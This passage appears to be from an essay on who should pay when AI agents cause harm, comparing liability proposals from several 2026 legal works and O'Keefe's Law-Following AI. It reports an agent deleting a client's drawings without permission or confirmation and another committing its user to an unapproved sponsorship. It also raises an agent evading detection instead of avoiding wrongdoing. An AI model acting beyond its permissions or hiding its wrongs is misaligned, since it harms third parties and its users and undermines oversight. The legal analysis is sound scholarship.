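In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Sanders (2026) argue that whoever deploys an agent should be liable for what it does. They argue that a company is liable for what its human writers publish and for the contracts its staff sign, and that using software should not change this. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to replace careful employees with less reliable software.

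Suppose a firm can employ a clerk for $50,000 a year whose mistakes cost other people $5,000, or run an agent for $10,000 whose mistakes cost other people $60,000. If the firm must pay for the mistakes of either, the clerk costs it $55,000 and the agent $70,000, so it chooses the clerk. If it didn't have to pay for the agent's mistakes, the agent would cost it only $10,000, so it would choose the agent and leave other people to bear the $60,000. Schneier and Sanders accept that full liability might make some AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable.

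The argument is convincing for a large company that puts a chatbot in front of its customers, but less so for the design firm, which cannot retrain the agent or inspect its model. It is also not always obvious who has deployed an agent. Schneier and Sanders ask whether Visa will take responsibility for purchases the customer does not want when they are made by a shopping agent from Visa and OpenAI. If it did, the company offering the agent would pay, not the person using it. In the shared-drive case, that company would be the provider.

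Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, explains this result by arguing that a user often resembles someone who hires an independent contractor. An employer controls how the work is done and generally pays for an employee's wrongs, while someone who hires a contractor sets only the goal and generally does not pay for harm the contractor causes. Yao applies this to a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos and woke to find that it had agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs. He had set the goal but had not approved the sponsorship.

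Yao would have courts sort such cases by using the log of what the user and agent did to answer four questions: whether a person had set a goal, whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harmful act, whether the act fell within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary, such as affecting a third party, without confirmation.

The agent deleted the drawings from the shared drive in a mistaken attempt to reach the manager's goal, but it had no permission to delete them and did not ask. Yao would probably treat the agent as a contractor and place most of the liability on the company that built it without a confirmation step. If no chain of steps had connected the tidying to the deletion, Yao would call it a frolic and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. In either case, the firm would pay little unless it had knowingly given the agent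 very broad authority.

Agents work more like contractors than employees, but the client could sue a human contractor, who might be insured, and cannot sue an agent. The contractor comparison therefore supports sparing the firm but doesn't show why the provider should pay. Yao bases the provider's liability on the missing confirmation step, which is an ordinary argument about design. The framework also needs reliable logs, which the company most likely to pay often controls. Yao argues that courts should count missing or selective logs against that company. This rule would help the client whichever route it chose.

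Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, doubt that courts should apply the law of human agents to software at all. That law relies partly on penalties that don't work on software, such as making a human agent repay any overspending. Desai and Riedl would instead use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. The interfaces that connect AI agents to other services can limit what the agents do, and training can make them more loyal to their users.

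Better engineering would prevent many losses, but it does not determine who pays for the rest. The client's storage service had this kind of interface and accepted the agent's request because the key was valid. An agent's loyalty to the firm might not protect the client either.

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe (2022), in *Law-Following AI 4*, is more concerned with deterrence than with compensation. If an agent tries to benefit its user, making the user pay for its wrongs should give the agent a reason to avoid them. O'Keefe gives four reasons not to rely on this:

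- A capable agent might avoid detection instead of avoiding the wrong.
- Scholars disagree about whether an AI system's acts can make its user vicariously liable at all.
- A human agent faces personal liability as well, so an AI agent would be under fewer constraints than a person doing the same job.
- An agent that can work out whether an act would make its user liable can already work out whether the act is illegal, so it would be simpler to require it to obey the law directly.

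O'Keefe considers the last reason the most decisive. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea of designing agents to obey human laws.

This is a persuasive account of how to influence an agent's behaviour. But vicarious liability also influences people, as O'Keefe acknowledges, since a firm that expects to pay has a reason to restrict its agent's access. It also compensates victims, which a duty on the agent cannot do, because the agent has nothing to pay with. And the agent on the shared drive might have deleted the drawings even if it had been trying to obey the law, because it had mistaken them for the firm's own copies.
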